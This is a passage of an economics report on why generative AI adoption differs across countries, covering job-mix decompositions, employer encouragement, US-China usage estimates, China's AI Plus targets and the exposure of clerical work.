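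3. Apply the same American rates to the European job mix. If 50% of Europeans work at desks, adoption would be 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40%. The drop from 44% to 40% is the composition effect, because only the jobs have changed.
4. Compare that with what Europeans do. If 50% of their desk workers and 15% of the others use AI, actual adoption is 32.5%. The other 7.5 points arise because Europeans use AI less often than Americans in the same kind of job.

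As a formula, where *X* stands for the shares of workers of each kind and *β* for their usage rates:

gap = (*X*<sub>US</sub> − *X*<sub>Europe</sub>) × *β*<sub>US</sub> + *X*<sub>Europe</sub> × (*β*<sub>US</sub> − *β*<sub>Europe</sub>)

Economists call the first part "explained" and the second "unexplained". The size of each part depends slightly on whose usage rates you use. With the European rates in the invented example, moving from the European to the American job mix raises adoption from 32.5% to 36%, so job mix explains 3.5 points instead of 4.

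Bick and colleagues start from the American rates and use six characteristics at once: age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size. For each country, they use a regression to estimate how much each characteristic changes a worker's chance of using AI when the others are equal. They pool both waves and leave out the self-employed.

The average gap calculated this way is 10.9 points, of which composition explains 6.1. About 4 of those 6.1 points come from occupation, industry and firm size together, and the other 2 from age, education and sex.

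Job mix in the strict sense, meaning occupation alone, explains somewhat less than 4 points of the 10.9-point gap. Some of the education effect arguably belongs to job mix too, because a country with many engineering jobs will train many engineers. Even if everything that composition explains were counted as job mix, it would account for a little over half the gap.

The share of the gap that composition explains is not very settled. It is 55% in the April 2026 version of the paper, but co-author Adam Blandin puts it at between a third and a half in the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption*. The abstract of a May revision describes the share only as important.

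The average also hides large differences between countries:

- **Sweden:** Composition explains the whole gap. With American workers and firms, Sweden would have almost the same adoption rate as the United States.
- **United Kingdom:** Composition explains none of it. With American workers and firms, British adoption would be even lower than it is.
- **Germany, France and Italy:** Composition explains part of the gap, but the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries* (2026) reports that a large share is left over in all three.

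The British result fits the exposure scores, since the United Kingdom scores slightly higher than the United States. Germany scores higher still, yet composition explains some of its gap. This can happen because exposure scores measure what AI could do, while the decomposition gives weight to the kinds of workers who do use it, such as programmers, managers, graduates and staff of large firms. A country can have many exposed office jobs and still have fewer of those workers.

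Occupation is also a poor predictor of which individuals use AI. Age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size together explain only 16 to 19% of the variation in use between workers within a country. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (2026) reports that more than 80% of US occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. So in most occupations, two people with the same job title may easily differ in whether they use AI.

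### Does encouragement follow from the jobs?

Bick and colleagues also asked workers whether their employer encourages them to use AI. In the United States 48% said yes, compared with 24% in both France and Italy. Among workers whose employer provided no AI training or tools, 47% of those who were encouraged used AI, compared with 10% of those who were not. Providing tools helped less. Among workers who had tools but neither encouragement nor training, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once they accounted for encouragement and tools.

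By a rough calculation, employer encouragement could account for about half of the 17-point gap in AI adoption between Italy and the United States. If encouragement raises a worker's chance of using AI by 37 points (47 minus 10), and the share of workers encouraged is 24 points lower in Italy, the difference would lower Italian adoption by 0.24 × 37, or about 9 points.

Bick and colleagues got a similar result when they added encouragement to the decomposition. Composition and encouragement together explain more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries, and 67% in the United Kingdom, which is again the exception. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. Adding it also raises the explained share of individual variation to between 42% and 47%.

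Composition accounts for 55% of the gap and encouragement alone for 80%. These shares add up to 135%, so the two explanations must overlap by at least 35% of the gap, or about 4 points. The 80% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that job mix decides adoption.

How to assign those 4 points depends on what causes what. A marketing agency has an obvious reason to encourage its staff to use a chatbot, unlike a roofing firm, so some encouragement follows from the jobs. It is hard to imagine encouragement changing which jobs people do. If the jobs and workers come first, composition still accounts for 6 points. In slides for the same study, the team says that composition and encouragement together explain about 90% of the average gap, or roughly 10 points, so encouragement adds about 4 points that composition can't account for. The 10.9 points would then split into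 about 4 for occupation, industry and firm size, 2 for age, education and sex, 4 for encouragement and 1 for everything else. By these approximate numbers, encouragement is partly a consequence of job mix and partly a separate cause about as large as job mix.

The part of the gap that job mix doesn't explain may have a lot to do with management. The team asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for it and deals with poor performance. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. This difference disappeared after the team accounted for whether the employer encouraged AI use and provided tools, so well-run firms seem to get more people using AI by promoting it. Official British figures from 2023 show a similar pattern among firms. AI was used by 2% of firms in the bottom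 tenth for management practices and 20% in the top tenth, and the link held after statisticians adjusted for firm size, age, industry and region.

There are three reasons to doubt that encouragement causes as much as these figures imply.

Managers' encouragement may be partly a result of AI adoption rather than a cause of it. *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"* (Demirer, 2026) describes how a worker can try a new tool, colleagues copy them, and a manager eventually notices and approves it. Personal computers spread partly like this in the early 1980s, when employees sneaked them into offices and expensed them as paperweights. The survey may also overstate the link because the same worker reports both their AI use and their manager's encouragement, and a daily user of AI is probably more likely to remember the manager's email about it.

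The gap also exists outside work. Demirer points out that 61% of Americans in the survey use generative AI privately, against 43 to 55% of people in the European countries. Employers don't decide whether people use it privately, so something broader also contributes to the gap. Employers may well matter too, since the private gap is smaller than the one at work. Awareness may be part of the explanation. About 12% in the United States gave never having heard of generative AI as a reason for not using it, compared with 15 to 23% in Europe.

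Finally, European employers may have good reasons not to encourage AI use. Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, asks whether weak encouragement is a sensible response to a country's labor laws, regulations and skills, or a failure inside firms, such as poor information or resistance from staff. If an employer can't easily reorganize jobs, the gains from AI may be too small to be worth promoting. Better managers alone would then do little to close the gap without changes to the law.

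Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The obvious test is for a large employer with offices in several countries to encourage a random half of its teams to use AI.

### Comparing countries at every level of income

The seven countries in the survey are all rich and have fairly similar jobs, so job mix can explain little of the difference in AI adoption between them. Suppose the share of workers who use AI is 30 percentage points higher in white-collar jobs than in other jobs. If two rich countries' white-collar shares differ by 5 points, job mix would produce an adoption gap of 1.5 points. The American and Indian shares differ by 47 points, which would produce a gap of about 14 points.

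Murugan and colleagues compared rich and poor countries and found that exposure to AI alone explains between 61% and 81% of the variation in adoption. But once they included the white-collar share and income per person in the regression, exposure explained almost no additional variation.

Job mix may still matter, because the white-collar share is a simple measure of it. That share tracks exposure so closely that the detailed scores add very little. In the regression, the white-collar share predicts adoption about as well as separate scores for 40 groups of occupations.

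A comparison of countries at one moment can't show whether office work or income is responsible for the gap in AI adoption. The two mostly rise together across the world, and a regression can separate causes only when they vary separately. Adding more countries wouldn't help much, since they would show the same pattern. The comparison also can't show what would happen if a country's job mix changed. Two countries might differ in adoption today because of something that happened 30 years ago, such as one of them putting computers in every school.

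Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, goes further by combining data on individual workers with comparisons between countries. The data come from face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work, and national shares ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

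Exposure strongly predicted AI use, which rose from 1.5% among the fifth of workers in the least exposed occupations to nearly 25% among the most exposed fifth. A worker's chance of using AI rose by 10.1 percentage points with each standard deviation of exposure. This fell to 6.6 points after Henseke adjusted for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 after further adjustments for workplace type and industry. Roughly half of the link between exposure and adoption therefore reflects who holds the exposed jobs and where they work.

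The strength of the link also varied widely between countries. In Romania and Portugal, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. The best predictor of a strong link was the share of a country's workers who use a computer almost all the time, with a correlation of 0.88. This makes sense because a bookkeeper who works on paper has no convenient way to use a chatbot. Lewandowski and colleagues similarly found that computer use accounts for much of the difference in exposure itself.

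Among countries with similar computer use, the link was stronger where more workers received training and where jobs involved more abstract thinking. National productivity made no difference once computer use was accounted for. At least within Europe, being rich seems to help mainly because more workers in rich countries use computers.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If only 3% of a country's workers use AI, adoption in the most exposed fifth can't be higher than 15%, even if every user is in that fifth. A country with low adoption therefore can't have a very strong link between exposure and adoption, whatever the reason for the low adoption. Henseke argues that the pattern isn't mechanical because adoption could also rise equally in all jobs. It could, but the limit still applies to countries with very low adoption, which included several of the 35 in 2024. Adoption has grown a lot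 since then, and the ranking of countries may have changed.

Henseke found that, within countries, workers with more say in how their workplace is run were more likely to turn exposure to AI into use. But the link between exposure and use wasn't significantly stronger in countries where workers have more say on average. An analysis of only the 35 national averages would have missed the effect of workers' say, which is clear among 28,000 employees.

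How people use AI also varies by country. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which tracks use of the company's Claude chatbot, finds that people in countries where Claude is popular hand over fewer whole tasks to it (automation) and more often work through tasks with it (augmentation). Differences in jobs could contribute, since programmers, for example, delegate more than teachers. But they can't explain the whole pattern, because it remains after Anthropic adjusts for each country's mix of tasks.

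One possible explanation is experience, since people who have used a chatbot for a year may have learned when to check its work. Another is that the few users in low-adoption countries are unusual. Anthropic's figures cover only its own customers, so they can't show which explanation is right. They do suggest that two countries with the same jobs and the same adoption rate might get quite different things out of AI.

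### What happened with earlier technologies

Earlier technologies spread in a similar pattern. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that a wide range of technologies reached rich countries first and poorer ones later. In a later study, which Henseke summarizes, the delays differed by decades even among advanced economies. Countries that had quickly adopted a technology's predecessor were usually quick to adopt the technology itself. For generative AI, the obvious predecessor is the computer, as Henseke's results would suggest.

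So far AI is following the same course. In 2025 more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used it, compared with fewer than 10% in Poland, Romania and Greece. The countries that led in 2021 mostly still lead, and the standard deviation across countries has doubled since then, from 4.9 points to 10. If history is a guide, the laggards will eventually catch up on adoption, but they may not catch up on how heavily they use AI. Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries now get new technologies much sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how heavily countries use them has widened.

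Europe has also often adopted new technology later than the United States. Demirer notes that American retailers adopted barcodes and scanners four to six years before European ones. Job mix is unlikely to explain that gap, since both had plenty of shops and cashiers.

Computers are the best-studied case. To explain the American lead over Europe in the 1990s and 2000s, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) compared ordinary European businesses with businesses in Europe owned by American multinationals. The American-owned ones hired from the same pool of workers and obeyed the same laws, but they scored higher on management, which accounted for most of their better returns from computers.

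This is stronger evidence than a comparison of countries, because the host country's workforce and regulations are the same for both groups. It isn't an experiment, since multinationals choose where to invest and may hire the best people. But a country's job mix can't explain why two employers in the same country get such different results from the same machines.

Managers had to reorganize their factories to get large productivity gains from electricity, according to an account by the economic historian Paul David that Blandin retells. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came only in the 1920s. Steam-powered factories had one big engine that turned a central shaft, with belts connecting it to every machine. Most owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. The gains came when they gave each machine its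 own small motor and could arrange the machines in the order the work was done. A survey in 1900 that asked factory owners whether they used electricity would have counted both kinds of factory as adopters.

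## AI adoption in the United States and China

If occupational mix determines how quickly people adopt generative AI, the United States should be well ahead of China, because a much larger share of Americans work at desks. Microsoft's usage data put the United States ahead by about 15 percentage points, but a survey of employees puts China ahead by 23.

### How big the gap should be

China had an estimated white-collar share of roughly 28% to 36%, compared with 61% for the United States, and an estimated exposure score of roughly 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.323 for the United States.

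Murugan and colleagues estimated expected AI use from exposure by fitting a straight line across 106 countries, using Microsoft's estimates of how many working-age people use generative AI. On that line, an exposure score 0.10 higher corresponds to about 20 more users per 100 working-age people. The American score is 0.053 to 0.072 higher than the Chinese score, so the expected US lead in use is 11 to 15 percentage points.

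Their other fitted lines give somewhat different estimates of the gap. When white-collar share is the only predictor of use, a share ten points higher goes with 5.4 more users per 100 people, and the expected gap is 13 to 18 points. That estimate attributes to job mix the effects of everything that tends to accompany office work, including wealth. Once they add national income, the 5.4 falls to 3.7 and the expected gap falls to between 9 and 12 points.

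All of these predictions assume that China uses AI at the average rate for a country with its job mix, but many countries don't match the average for theirs. Norway and Japan have almost the same exposure scores (0.320 and 0.316), but Microsoft puts AI use at 48.6% in Norway and 22.5% in Japan. The United Arab Emirates leads the world at 70.1% with a score of only 0.281. A country's AI use can evidently differ by 15 points or more from the level its exposure score predicts, for reasons unrelated to its jobs.

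The line is also less reliable than it would be with 106 separate estimates. Microsoft gives the same figure, 10.1%, for 12 West African countries from Benin to Togo, so it seems to have made one estimate for the whole region.

Usage data from the American AI companies can't show how adoption in the United States compares with adoption in China, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. The United States should have four to six times as many Claude users per person as China, according to the line that Murugan and colleagues fitted, but the data can't test that prediction.

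### The published figures

Of the main sources, only Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates use among the whole working-age population of both countries. The 23-point Chinese lead comes from *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll by the public relations firm Edelman. People's Daily Online's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) reports a survey of professionals by the recruitment site Zhaopin with Peking University and others, and a survey of firms by the consultancy KPMG. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes China's official internet statistics, counts users of generative AI.

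The table sets these beside the American figures from Bick and colleagues and the Census Bureau.

| Source and date | Who it covers | What counts as use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, early 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 | Any use of a generative AI product | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Employees answering online | Using AI in their job at least weekly | 37% | 60% |
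| Bick and colleagues, early 2026 | Workers answering online | Using generative AI for their job | 43% | None |
| CNNIC, June 2025 | The whole population | Using generative AI | None | 36.5% |
| Zhaopin, November 2026 | Professionals | Using AI tools at least weekly | None | 97.5% |
| Census Bureau, late 2025 | Firms | Using AI in any business function | About 18% | None |
| KPMG, autumn 2026 | Firms | Using AI agents in the IT department | None | 81% |

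The three American figures for people run from 31% to 43%, a fairly narrow range given how much the questions differ, while the Chinese figures run from 16% to 97.5%.

The American figure for firms comes from the broader question that the Census Bureau adopted in November 2025. The older figure of about 10% covered only AI use in production, so comparing it with a broad Chinese survey makes China's lead among firms look much larger than it is.

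### What Microsoft's estimate leaves out

Microsoft's figures put the gap between the two countries at 14.9 points in early 2026, at the top of the predicted range of 11 to 15. China's 16.4% is also in line with rates in countries with similar exposure scores, such as Thailand (12.4%), Turkey (17.4%) and Mexico (20.1%). The gap was already 10.9 points in the first half of 2025 and 12 in the second. By the second quarter of 2026 the American figure had reached 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's next report.

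Microsoft's method for estimating AI use in China has limitations. It starts from anonymous usage records from more than a billion Windows devices, then adjusts for other kinds of device, how many people are online and population, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Someone who uses a chatbot only on a phone never appears in the Windows records, so Microsoft has to infer that person's habits from those of PC users. Its records are also thin in parts of China, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that estimates there are more uncertain.

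Microsoft also counts only certain products. The list Murugan and colleagues give includes the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen, but leaves out Tencent's Yuanbao, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89%, which is hard to believe unless Doubao is missing from the total.

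The omission of Doubao might also explain an odd result from early 2026. Microsoft's estimate for China rose by 0.1 points that quarter, the smallest rise of any economy in its table, while Japan gained 3.4 points and South Korea 6.4. If many Chinese users moved from DeepSeek to Doubao, AI use in China would appear flat, but Microsoft's data can't show whether they did.

CNNIC's count suggests that Microsoft's estimate misses many Chinese users. CNNIC reported that 515 million people, or 36.5% of the population, were using generative AI in June 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the same half-year was 15.4% of people aged 15 to 64, and even 15.4% of the entire population would be only about 217 million. The official count may be too high, since people who tried a chatbot once can describe themselves as users, and the Chinese government has an interest in a high number. But overcounting would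 have to account for about 300 million people to explain the whole gap.

CNNIC's 36.5% for China and Microsoft's 26.3% for the United States cover the same period, but comparing them is worthless because the two organizations count in entirely different ways. The ten-point lead that the comparison would give China shows how easily somebody could produce a headline favoring either country.

Microsoft's estimates disagree with surveys even where American AI products are freely available. Microsoft puts AI use in France 16.5 points above that in the United States, but Bick and colleagues found that Americans use AI more than the French, both at work and in private. If Microsoft's method can be that far off for France and the United States, its 15-point gap between the United States and China, where its data are worse, is weak evidence of a real difference.

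India is a separate problem for the job-mix explanation. It has a much smaller white-collar share than China (14%), so the fitted line predicts 7 to 11 fewer users per 100 people. But Microsoft's figures put India ahead, at 17.6% to China's 16.4%. Anyone who trusts the Chinese figure because it fits the predicted gap with the United States has to explain why it doesn't fit the predicted gap with India. If the Chinese figure is too low, India's result is easier to explain, but the American lead is also smaller.

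### Who answered the survey that put China ahead

In an Edelman survey, 60% of employees in China and 37% in the United States said they used AI in their job at least weekly. Edelman interviewed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. It asked only those employed by an organization how often they used "artificial intelligence such as machine learning, natural language processing, and generative AI" in their job.

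The question's wording covers much more than chatbots, so a quality inspector whose cameras use machine learning to find scratches could truthfully say yes without ever having used generative AI. The American figure is still in line with other surveys, since 43% of workers used generative AI for their job a few months later, and some of them would use it less than weekly.

The Chinese figure is harder to interpret, partly because the question excluded the self-employed, who in China include most farmers and many shopkeepers and drivers. Edelman balanced its samples by age, gender and region, but people who answer online surveys still tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. That matters much more in China, where 22% of workers are in agriculture, than in the United States.

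Edelman found weekly use at work of 61% in Brazil, about the same as in China, but Microsoft's figure for Brazil is 19.1%, well below its figure for the United States. ChatGPT is available in Brazil, so a product list that omits Doubao can't explain the mismatch there. More likely, online panels in middle-income countries overrepresent office workers, and if that is true of Brazil, it is probably true of China.

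Suppose the 60% figure is right for white-collar workers, who make up 28% to 36% of the Chinese workforce, and that 10% of everyone else uses AI weekly (an invented number). The national figure would then be roughly 24% to 28%, below the American 37%. Chinese office workers would still use AI more than American ones.

In the same poll, 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 32% of Americans, and 54% said they embraced its growing use, against 17%. People who like a technology probably use it more, although they may also be more willing to report using it. The share of managers in each sample also affects the result. Across all five countries, an average of 63% of people who managed a team used AI weekly, compared with 25% of those who didn't. But for this to explain a 23-point gap in weekly use by itself, the share of managers would have to be about 60 percentage points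 higher in the Chinese sample than in the American one, so other factors must contribute.

Zhaopin's 97.5% for weekly use comes from an even narrower group, professionals reached by a survey whose lead organizer runs a recruitment website. Daily use is much lower, at 47.8%, or about half the weekly figure. The same survey implies that 78.2% of professionals used AI weekly in 2025, already 18 points above Edelman's figure for that year. The survey is good evidence that AI has become routine in Chinese offices, but it provides no evidence about manual workers such as bricklayers.

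KPMG's figure for firms has the same weakness. KPMG found that 81% of the Chinese companies it surveyed had AI agents in their IT departments, against 69% worldwide. Only about 18% of American firms used AI for anything in late 2025, so the companies in the survey must be larger or more technically advanced than most. The 12-point Chinese lead over the world average may be real among such companies, but it doesn't show that China leads the United States, and it can't be extended to the millions of small firms that employ most people.

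### What the AI Plus targets count

China's government announced its AI Plus initiative in 2024, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published a detailed directive in August 2025. *The AI Plus initiative*, by the Chinese policy research firm Trivium China, attributes the urgency partly to demography. About 22% of Chinese people are over 60, and that share should reach 32.5% by 2035. As the workforce shrinks, the government needs each worker to produce more and hopes AI will help.

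The directive covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. The State Council's main targets are for the penetration rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The State Council's directive doesn't specify what the 70% is a percentage of, which could be firms, workers, households or devices sold. The target covers terminals, which are devices, and the products that the State Council wants to promote include AI phones, connected cars, home gadgets and wearables. A family that buys a phone with a built-in assistant might count toward the target, and so might a bank that rebuilds its lending around AI. The target is therefore not comparable with the figures of 18% of American firms and 43% of American workers, although people often shorten it to 70% adoption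 in key sectors, which sounds like a share of firms.

Vague targets are easy to meet on paper. For example, a district official who has to show progress on AI Plus might ask a packaging company with 200 employees whether it uses AI. The manager could buy a customer-service chatbot, put it on the website and answer yes, while customers keep phoning in their orders and the same three clerks keep typing them into the same spreadsheet.

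This company is an adopter by any ordinary definition, including the one the Census Bureau now uses. A survey of its workers might find no users, unless clerks who had heard about the chatbot falsely claimed to use it. A competitor's clerks might paste customers' emails into Doubao on their own phones to draft quotations, saving an hour a day, while their manager, who doesn't know, tells the official that the company doesn't use AI. Official figures would then count the first company and leave out the competitor, even though only the competitor gains something from AI. Microsoft's estimate would probably miss the competitor's clerks too.

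In the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace*, Ian Lee, an executive at the staffing company Adecco, says, "You cannot have AI in a bad process." Lee argues that managers have to work out how a job moves through the business, and who is responsible for it, before they decide what to automate. A firm with 20 or 30 employees may have nobody assigned to do this.

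It is unknown how much of Chinese adoption resembles the packaging company's. Zhaopin's researchers found that 59.7% of companies had used "digital employees" to some degree, but only 13.4% had put them on the formal headcount and given them performance indicators. Even the second figure doesn't prove that the tools do useful work, because a company can easily set indicators for a chatbot whether or not it is useful. The State Council seems aware of the danger, since its directive lists wasteful AI investment as a risk and promises better assessment of the state's own spending.

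The targets are also unlikely to be the main reason for the high survey figures. Edelman surveyed private individuals, who had no adoption figures to report to a ministry, and Zhaopin's respondents were describing their own habits. Pressure to report adoption matters more for surveys of firms, and most for any future announcement that China has reached 70%.

It is unclear whether the targets speed up real use. Trivium China cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that central planning is poorly suited to a general-purpose technology, because small and medium-sized firms in countless industries have to adopt it, and they do so faster under market pressure. Trivium's analysts partly agree, but add that Chinese consumers are used to digital platforms and payments and tend to take up new technologies quickly. If both are right, China could have a huge number of people chatting with AI but rather fewer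 firms that have changed how they work. CNNIC's count includes those people, but nobody has a good count of the firms.

### Whether the prediction holds

The prediction can't yet be judged. Microsoft's figures support it in both direction and size, although they leave out much of the Chinese market. Edelman's figures contradict it, but they exclude most of the Chinese workers the prediction is about.

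China's occupational mix, though, makes it harder to match the United States in generative AI use at work, where the American rate is 43%. White-collar workers are only 28% to 36% of China's workforce, so even if 90% of them used generative AI for their job, they would contribute only 25 to 32 percentage points to the national rate. To reach 43%, between 17% and 25% of all other workers, including farmers, factory workers and couriers, would also have to use it for work. In the United States and Europe, fewer than 27% of personal service workers do, and they work around office technology that a farmer in Henan doesn't have. China could reach the American rate, but it would need extremely high adoption in its offices and substantial adoption outside them.

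The share of all workers who use generative AI for their job is probably lower in China than in the United States, as the two countries' job mixes suggest. The size of the gap is unknown, and China may be ahead among office workers. Job mix is a weaker predictor of overall use, including use at home, because people in any job can use a free chatbot on a phone.

Researchers could answer most of this with a single survey that put the questions Bick and colleagues asked in seven countries to a random sample of Chinese workers, including those in villages and small towns. The survey would need to name Doubao and DeepSeek as examples alongside ChatGPT. The question about hours of use would be especially valuable because it would identify workers who don't use AI, such as the packaging company's clerks.

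## Clerical work

The white-collar workers in these comparisons include managers, engineers and teachers as well as clerks, and AI affects their jobs very differently. A good chatbot can help engineers do their work without replacing them, but a company that uses one to enter data may need fewer data entry clerks. Employers of clerks therefore have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, though the benefit to the rest of the country is less clear.

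### Why clerical jobs score highest

A job's exposure score is an average across its tasks, which hides how much the tasks differ. An office manager might write minutes, schedule meetings, interview applicants and settle arguments between colleagues. If those tasks scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average would be 0.5. A data entry clerk who types in forms, checks them, corrects mistakes and sends out reminders might score between 0.6 and 0.7 on all four tasks. If AI took over everything it does well, the office manager would still have half a job and more time for interviews, while the clerk would have almost nothing left to do.

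Gmyrek and colleagues therefore sort occupations by both the average score of their tasks and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Occupations with more than minimal exposure fall into four gradients:

- **Gradient 1:** low average exposure and very varied tasks. AI can help with a few of them, and the rest need a person.
- **Gradient 2:** moderate exposure, with a mixture of tasks.
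- **Gradient 3:** high exposure and a growing risk of automation.
- **Gradient 4:** the highest exposure and little variation, so nearly every task is within AI's reach. Most of these occupations are clerical, and the others include computer-based jobs such as insurance agent.

The lower gradients, which include psychologists and public relations specialists, point to augmentation because a person still has to do the rest of the job. The top gradient points to automation because little of the job is left. In the 135 countries that Gmyrek and colleagues cover, about 17% of workers are in gradients 1 and 2, and 8% are in gradients 3 and 4. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) puts only 3.3% of workers worldwide in gradient 4.

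Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study of American online platform data by Hampole and others, who found that demand for workers fell as the average AI exposure of their tasks rose, but increased when exposure varied more from task to task. Jurowetzki, Squicciarini and Abbonato (2025) also rank clerks highest in *Mapping AI's Labor Impact*. They used language models to rate tasks from the American occupational database, and judged up to 61% of clerical tasks highly suitable for AI, compared with about 20% in service and sales.

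### Do more clerks mean faster adoption?

The more clerks a company employs, the more reason it has to adopt AI. Suppose an insurer pays 300 clerks €40,000 a year each, and AI would save a fifth of their time. That would save the work of 60 clerks, or €2.4 million a year, which would probably cover the cost of connecting the AI to the insurer's records. A builder with five clerks would save only €40,000 a year, and might pay a consultant more than that to set it up. A country with many clerks should have more companies like the insurer, and so adopt AI faster.

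How clerical work affects AI adoption depends on where the clerks work as well as how many there are. If a country's clerks are mostly lone bookkeepers in small firms, as many Italian ones are, few employers will save enough to justify adopting AI.

The insurer's savings on clerks raise the country's output only if the 60 clerks find other useful work. Such work would probably be easier to find in Japan, which is short of workers, than in a country with high unemployment.

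How many clerks would have to move to other work depends partly on how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper. In OpenAI's report *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, Richmond (2026) estimates that a 10% price cut would raise demand for the typical occupation's output by about 7%. If AI reduced both the labor needed per unit and the price by 10%, employment would fall by almost 4% (0.9 × 1.07 = 0.963). For customer service representatives, demand would rise by an estimated 10%, so employment would fall by only about 1%. These demand increases are modeled guesses that nobody has yet observed.

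Richmond uses them to sort more than 2,600 occupations in three steps:

1. If AI could do less than half of a job, Richmond expects little immediate change.
2. For the other jobs, Richmond estimates whether extra demand would outweigh the labor that AI saves. If it would, the job may grow.
3. If it wouldn't, the job will probably be reorganized when it needs a person for legal, physical or personal reasons. Otherwise it has "higher automation potential".

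The last group includes customer service representatives and employment agents. It covers the jobs in which the savings argument should apply most, though it isn't identical to clerical work. It makes up 14% of workers in the EU and 18% in the United States. Within the EU, the share is highest in Germany and Greece (17% each) and Italy (16%), and lowest in Latvia and Lithuania (9% each).

These shares reflect only the job mix, and Richmond warns that they don't measure adoption speed. For comparison, the last column of the table shows actual use, from the survey by Bick and colleagues.

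| Country | Higher automation potential | May grow with AI | Share of working hours spent using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 12% | 5.2% |
| Germany | 17% | 12% | Under 1.8% |
| Italy | 16% | 10% | Under 1.8% |
| France | 13% | 13% | Under 1.8% |
| Netherlands | 13% | 16% | About 2.6% |
| Sweden | 10% | 16% | About 2.6% |

The European data contradict the savings argument. Germany and Italy have the most jobs that AI could automate, yet their workers spend less time using AI than Dutch and Swedish workers. Italy also had the lowest share of workers using it at all, at 26%. Greek firms are among the slowest in the EU to adopt AI, while Swedish and Finnish firms are among the fastest, although only 10% and 11% of workers there have jobs with higher automation potential. The United States fits the argument, with both the largest share of these jobs and the heaviest use. Six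 countries are too few to rule out a small effect, but a large one should be visible.

The share of jobs that may grow with AI matches European use better, though it can't explain why Americans use AI so much more. People may be quicker to take up AI when it helps them do more work than when it threatens their jobs.

Japan's jobs are about as exposed as American ones, yet Microsoft estimates AI use there at 22.5%, well below the American figure. Use was rising fast in early 2026, so Japan may be starting late rather than moving slowly.

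One possible explanation for countries like these is that a large clerical staff is a sign of an organization that is slow to adopt new technology. An office that needs three people to print, stamp and file each invoice has more to gain from AI than one that bought invoicing software in 2005, but it has also gone twenty years without buying that software. Its records are probably on paper, and the habits that kept them there will probably delay AI too.

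The ILO data offer some support for the idea that a large clerical workforce signals slow AI adoption. Workers in gradient 4 use computers less than those in gradient 3 and do more physical work, probably because many clerks handle documents and help run events. Computer use was the best predictor of whether exposed European workers used AI. This doesn't prove the idea, since a country may have many clerks simply because it has many banks. A better explanation for Italy may be that few employers there encourage their staff to use AI.

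### What AI did for customer support agents

Among kinds of clerical work, researchers have measured AI's effects best in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. The agents answered technical questions in chats that typically lasted 40 minutes. Over the fall and winter of 2020–21, the company introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models and further trained on conversations, including those of the company's best agents. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, and agents could edit or ignore its suggestions.

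Only a small pilot was randomized, although the study is often called an experiment. In the main rollout, agents got access at different times, partly because only two employees ran the training sessions and the company had paid for a limited number of licenses. Managers also spread each team across several sessions so that someone was always available to answer customers. Within a typical team, the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

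This let the researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which compared how each agent's results changed after getting the assistant with how results changed over the same months for agents who didn't have it. Agents who got the assistant went from resolving 2.0 issues an hour to 2.5, a rise of 25%. Some of that would have happened anyway, because agents get better with experience and some months are easier than others. After allowing for this, the researchers attributed a 15% rise to the AI.

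The gains went mainly to weaker and newer agents. Less skilled agents resolved about 30% more issues an hour, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Agents seem to have learned from the suggestions, because during software outages they still did better than before they had the assistant. Newer agents also became less likely to quit. About 60% of agents in the industry leave each year, so there are always many beginners who could benefit.

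If agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, a company can resolve 15% more issues in the same hours or the same number in 13% fewer hours (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which happened because they had no data on wages or on the company's total demand for workers. The AI assistant they studied predates ChatGPT and only advised human agents, while companies can now let AI answer customers directly. Salesforce, an American software company, cut 4,000 customer service jobs in 2025, and its chief executive said he needed "less heads".

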